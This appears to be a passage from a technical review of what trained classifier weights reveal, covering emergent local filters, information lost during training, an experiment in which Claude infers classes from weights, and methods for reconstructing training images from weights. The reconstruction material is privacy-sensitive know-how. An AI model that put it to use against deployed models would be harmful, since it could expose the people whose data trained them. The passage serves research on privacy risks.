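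Ingrosso and Goldt also tested which property of the data produced the local filters. They replaced the inputs with Gaussian samples that had the same means and covariances but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no local filters appeared, so the filters depended on statistical structure beyond means and covariances. The network used this structure only later in training, as in the work of Refinetti and colleagues, and the filters became local at about the same time.

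The result concerns only hidden neurons. In the main experiments, all output weights had the same fixed value, so they contained no information about what the network had learned. Local filters also appeared when the output weights were trained.

Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained to classify ordinary images do not develop convolutional structure without additional measures, such as removing weights or adding special penalties. MNIST digits are also centred, which makes fixed positions useful. When a fully connected network produces a digit at a fixed place, it does so partly because the digit is there in the training images.

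### What training discards

In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023) tracked how well a decoder could recover inputs from a classifier's activations during training. They tested a linear classifier, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-10 on four image datasets, with five runs each. At selected steps, they trained a new decoder of the same design.

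In all three classifiers, the reconstruction error stayed nearly constant at first, then fell, and finally rose again, while classification accuracy kept improving. This pattern was strongest in the last layers and hardly noticeable in the early ones. It appeared in networks with and without convolutions, so it does not distinguish the two architectures.

For the linear classifier, Schneider and Prabhushankar proved that simple data can produce the fall and later rise. Suppose a feature occurs in only one class, with a strength of 1 in some pictures and 3 in others. Before training, the outputs are the same for every picture, so a decoder can return only an average. Later the network might assign the class a probability of 0.2 when the strength is 1 and 0.6 when it is 3, and the decoder can recover both strengths by multiplying by 5. By the end, both probabilities are close to 1, so the decoder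 can do no better than return 2 for both.

The feature whose strength disappears in this model is a useful one, so the proof does not show that networks discard irrelevant detail. Better evidence for that comes from a separate experiment, in which Schneider and Prabhushankar used the features of a VGG trained on CIFAR10 to predict whether red, green or blue was the strongest colour in a picture. Accuracy on this task peaked roughly when the reconstruction error was lowest and then declined. Further training had made information about colour harder to recover, although the network was still getting better at recognising its original classes.

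The order of the phases may depend on the layer and the setup. In Schneider and Vlachos's earlier experiment, the error was lowest before any training, rose during the first epochs and then fell slightly. Both experiments decode activations, and neither measures how much of an input's appearance the output weights contain.

### Inferring the classes from weights alone

The output weights of a convolutional network can show which classes are similar without showing what they look like. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small convolutional classifiers as text. Each classifier had three convolutional layers and about 125,000 weights. Claude did not know the names of the datasets or classes and could not run the networks. The table gives the results for fully trained networks when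 Claude was asked to describe the images and classes.

| Training data | Channels per layer | Test accuracy | Claude's description | Classes named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 16, 32, 64 | 82.36% | Correct | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR10 | 62, 68, 25 | 83.95% | Correct | 10 of 10 |
| Japanese characters | 16, 32, 64 | 97.84% | Strokes, taken for digits | 0 of 10 |
| Japanese characters | 62, 68, 25 | 97.95% | No answer | – |
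| Satellite images | 13, 33, 77 | 99.57% | Animal photographs | 0 of 6 |

Changing the layer sizes made no difference on CIFAR10, but each row is a single run, and Ahmed didn't test any fully connected networks. High accuracy wasn't enough for success, since Claude failed on the most accurate classifier.

The correct answers on CIFAR10 relied on knowing the dataset. Several hidden neurons had output weights of one sign for the four vehicle classes and the opposite sign for the six animal classes. Claude found this division and matched it to the standard order of the CIFAR10 labels. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to other outputs without changing what the network had learned. In this test, Claude had to name the dataset. It again found the four outputs that belonged together, but it kept the class names in their standard order, and its interpretations of all nine class pairs were wrong.

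In a network trained on greyscale characters, the first-layer weights for red, green and blue had stayed about as close together as they were at the start of training, as one would expect if the three colour channels were identical. From this, Claude correctly concluded that the images were greyscale, but the evidence was weak, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food showed the same pattern.

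For the satellite images, Claude correctly found that a hidden feature supported output 4, but mistook it for a detector of dark green. The feature responded to green but not to darkness. Claude concluded that the class was "frog", but it was trees.

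## Can individual training inputs be recovered from the weights?

Researchers have recovered individual training images from a network's weights, but only when the network had many weights and few training images. A one-layer MNIST classifier has only 7,840 output weights, far too few to determine its 60,000 training images, which contain about 47 million pixel values. Each weight gives at most one equation, so there are 6,000 unknown pixel values per equation, and infinitely many training sets would fit. The precision of the weights doesn't make up for this, because at 32 bits each they take up 31 kilobytes, compared with 47 megabytes for the images at one byte per pixel.

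### What the maximum margin fixes in one layer

During training, w_k is a signed sum of every picture the network has used. As training continues, its direction approaches that of a sum with fewer terms. This limit result applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by α multiplies every output by α^L for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks qualify if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first layer. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that linear predictors also qualify, so the result covers a one-layer classifier without biases.

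The theorem is by Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020). It concerns gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the cross-entropy loss, after the network has learned to classify every training picture correctly. The direction of the weights then approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for the maximum-margin problem, in which every correct logit must lead by at least 1. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* states these conditions for several classes. If θ stands for all the weights together and c is the correct class of picture i, the main condition is

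θ = Σ_i Σ_(j≠c) λ_ij ∇_θ (z_c(x_i) − z_j(x_i)).

Each coefficient λ_ij is nonnegative, and is zero unless the correct class's logit exceeds class j's by exactly 1. Images with this minimum gap are on the margin.

In a one-layer classifier, z_c − z_j equals (w_c − w_j)·x_i. Its gradient is x_i for w_c, −x_i for w_j and zero for the other weight vectors. Collecting the terms for class k gives

w_k = Σ_(i in class k) (Σ_(j≠k) λ_ij) x_i − Σ_(i not in class k) λ_ik x_i.

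A class's weight vector is thus a positive combination of that class's margin pictures, minus a combination of the margin pictures from other classes that come closest to being mistaken for it.

In the three-pixel example, both pictures are on the margin, and w_A is ½(1, 1, 0) − ½(1, 0, 1) = (0, ½, −½). The pictures (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would give the same weights. So even with only two training pictures, we cannot tell from w_A and w_B whether the first pixel was white or black.

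### More equations from hidden layers

In a network with hidden layers, every weight supplies an equation of this kind. Take a network with a single output, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, and let y_i be 1 or −1 accordingly. The incoming weights of first-layer neuron j then satisfy

u_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij x_i,

where s_ij is the rate at which the output rises with the neuron's weighted sum for picture i. It is zero if the neuron is inactive. Because s_ij differs between neurons, 1,000 neurons give up to 1,000 different mixtures of the same pictures.

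The mixtures differ only if the network is nonlinear. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Reconstruction* that in a linear network with one hidden layer, all the equations depend on the single sum Σ λ_i y_i x_i, however wide the layer is. If the hidden neurons square their weighted sums, the equations determine only a matrix of products between pixels. With third or higher powers, the equations determine every margin input in almost all cases, provided that the inputs are linearly independent and have length 1, and that the layer is wide enough. For third powers and 784 pixels, the theorem requires at least 307,720 hidden neurons. It does not cover ReLU.

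### Images recovered from small training sets

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues were the first to recover many training images from a classifier by solving these equations. Their typical network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and classified digits as odd or even, or images as animals or vehicles. The digit network had about 1.8 million weights, compared with 392,000 pixel values in 500 training images.

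The search starts from twice as many random images as there are training images. It adjusts their pixels and coefficients to bring the sum of gradients as close as possible to the trained weights. Penalties discourage negative coefficients and pixel values outside the permitted range.

Haim and colleagues trained networks on 500 pictures and recovered dozens of them from the weights, with some noise. The networks also generalised beyond their training data, classifying 88.0% of test digits and 77.6% of test photographs correctly. By comparison, at most three or four of the 1,000 first-layer weight images resembled a training picture, and activation maximisation produced only blurred or noisy class images.

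The well-recovered pictures were on the margin, as the theory predicts. These are the pictures the network comes closest to misclassifying, so they can be poor representatives of their class. Recovery became harder as the training set grew from 50 to 1,000 pictures.

Haim and colleagues judged success by measuring the structural similarity between the candidates and the real training pictures. They ran 100 searches per network, which for 500 training pictures gives 100,000 candidates, many of them noise. Someone without the training set couldn't use this comparison to pick out the good ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the weights contain the training pictures than that an outsider could identify them among the candidates.

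*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* extends the method to more classes and counts a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity to a training picture exceeds 0.4.

| Fully connected classifier | Training pictures | Good reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, 1,000 neurons per hidden layer | 500 (CIFAR10) | 40 |
| 10 classes, 1,000 neurons per hidden layer | 500 (CIFAR10) | 101 |
| 100 classes, 10,000 neurons per hidden layer | 5,000 (CIFAR100) | A few dozen |

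With more classes, more pictures are on the margin, which probably explains the rise from 40 to 101.

Weight decay often made recovery easier. The equations then hold wherever the penalised loss has zero slope, as in the formula of Yeh and colleagues, so ordinary starting weights are enough. Without weight decay, the equations hold only in the limit, and Haim and colleagues needed very small starting weights in the first layer to get good results.

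Weight decay also made it possible to recover training images from a convolutional network, which Haim and colleagues had not managed. But that network had only one convolutional layer, with 864 weights, followed by a fully connected layer with about 30 million, so the result is weak evidence about deep convolutional networks. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes this family of methods as limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

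How clearly inputs can be reconstructed also depends on the optimiser. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, adapted the equations to Adam and to Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. In their main experiments, Muon-trained networks gave the clearest reconstructions, ordinary gradient descent gave coarser ones, and Adam gave mostly unrecognisable ones. In the limit they analyse for Adam, the optimiser's part of the equations contains only the positions and signs of the largest weights. A different method might still recover inputs from Adam-trained networks, so using Adam doesn't guarantee privacy.

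### Recovery from output weights alone

The output weights can be enough to recover the training inputs if the network has enough hidden neurons. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Only the p output weights are trained, starting from zero, so they are a weighted sum of the training images' feature vectors. The researchers search for n images whose feature vectors can be combined to give the same output weights. They conclude that this recovers the whole training set when p is much larger than d × n, where d is the number of values per image and n is the number of training images.

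The proof covers part of the claim that individual training inputs can be recovered from the weights. It assumes that the features of the candidate images can be combined to give the feature vector of every training image, and shows that each candidate must then be close to some training image. In practice, only the output weights are known, and these are a single combination of the training images' feature vectors. The proof that two candidates cannot both be close to the same training image covers only training sets of two images.

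In experiments with 100 photographs of frogs and trucks, d × n was 307,200, and the reconstruction error dropped once p passed roughly that number. With ten times as many output weights, all 100 reconstructions looked like the originals, although ReLU networks returned photographic negatives in some runs. The method also worked when all layers were trained. In one case, Iurada and colleagues recovered 100 photographs from ten classes using a network with 1.2 million output weights, which implies a hidden layer of about 123,000 neurons.

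Ordinary classifiers are far below this threshold. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR10 has 5,120 output weights, and its training set contains 154 million pixel values, 30,000 times as many. Iurada and colleagues suspect that a whole training set can't be recovered far below the threshold, though a few unusual pictures might be.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that training inputs can be approximately recovered when the hidden weights are random, assuming that the search finds the best possible solution. It also shows that the required network width depends on the number of directions in which the inputs vary rather than on the number of pixels. When all layers are trained, the change in the first-layer weights reveals these directions, because every update to those weights is a combination of inputs.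 On artificial data with 60 input values that varied in only 30 directions, using these directions roughly halved the width needed.

### Different training sets that fit the same weights

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that the equations Haim and colleagues solve have infinitely many solutions. Suppose two pictures of the same class, x₁ and x₂, with coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, activate the same neurons in a network with one hidden ReLU layer. The network is linear on both, so the equations depend on them only through λ₁ + λ₂ and λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂. Their average, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂ and given the coefficient λ₁ + λ₂, fits equally well.

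Conversely, a picture with coefficient 2 can be split into two with coefficient 1, one with a certain pixel 0.1 brighter and the other with that pixel 0.1 darker, as long as no neuron switches on or off and both pictures keep their class.

Splits can be arbitrarily large if the training pictures leave some direction unused, such as a corner pixel that is black in every MNIST picture. In the limit, the first-layer weights are combinations of training pictures, so they are zero at that pixel. Setting that pixel to 1,000 in one copy and −1,000 in the other therefore still satisfies every equation. Requiring brightness to be non-negative rules out any such split, because two non-negative values average to zero only if both are zero. It doesn't rule out blends, since the average of two valid pictures is also valid.

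Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, then started searches for these points at various distances. The searches all ended with nearly the same loss, between 330 and 332, but those that started farther from the correct distance gave worse reconstructions, so the loss could not be used to tell which reconstruction was right. In another experiment, they added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR photographs. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions contained vague traces of a few training pictures, and with a shift of 5 they contained none. The reconstructions resembled averages of several photographs.

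These results are compatible with those of Iurada and colleagues, who make different assumptions. They assume that the length of each input and the starting output weights are known. Their hidden layers are also so wide that two different pictures would hardly ever activate exactly the same neurons, which prevents exact blends. Random hidden weights also respond to the corner pixel, unlike weights trained to the limit. The network that Refael and colleagues trained on random points had 1,000 output weights for 392,000 unknown values, far below the threshold. But it had about twice as many weights in total as unknowns, so having more equations than unknowns does not ensure recovery.

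The effect of longer training is less settled. Refael and colleagues conclude that it protects the data, because larger splits become possible as the weights approach the limit. Haim and colleagues found that it improved reconstructions, although 10,000 passes through the data gave results similar to those from a million. Both findings could be right, because the proof concerns which solutions exist rather than which one a search finds.

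### Networks that ignore reflections, rotations or shifts

Some networks are designed to give a picture and its mirror image the same score, so the equations are identical whichever version was in the training set. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* tested such networks with groups of reflections and rotations. The searches often ended near the average of a picture's equivalent versions, such as a 3 superimposed on its mirror image. Gradient descent makes this more likely because a candidate that has become symmetric stays symmetric.

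Results were worse for larger groups and larger training sets. Generating the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, which favours smooth images, helped. For 50 MNIST digits, it reduced the average structural dissimilarity from 0.464 to 0.285 with two equivalent versions of each digit, and from 0.471 to 0.314 with eight.

Convolutional networks with global average pooling have a similar symmetry, because moving a digit hardly changes its pooled features. If searches drifted towards the average here too, they would approach the digit averaged over all positions, which is almost uniformly grey. The paper did not test shifts, so this is only a prediction. Flattening the feature maps instead of pooling them should avoid the problem. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* recovered pictures from a small convolutional network that passed its feature maps directly to a fully connected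 layer.
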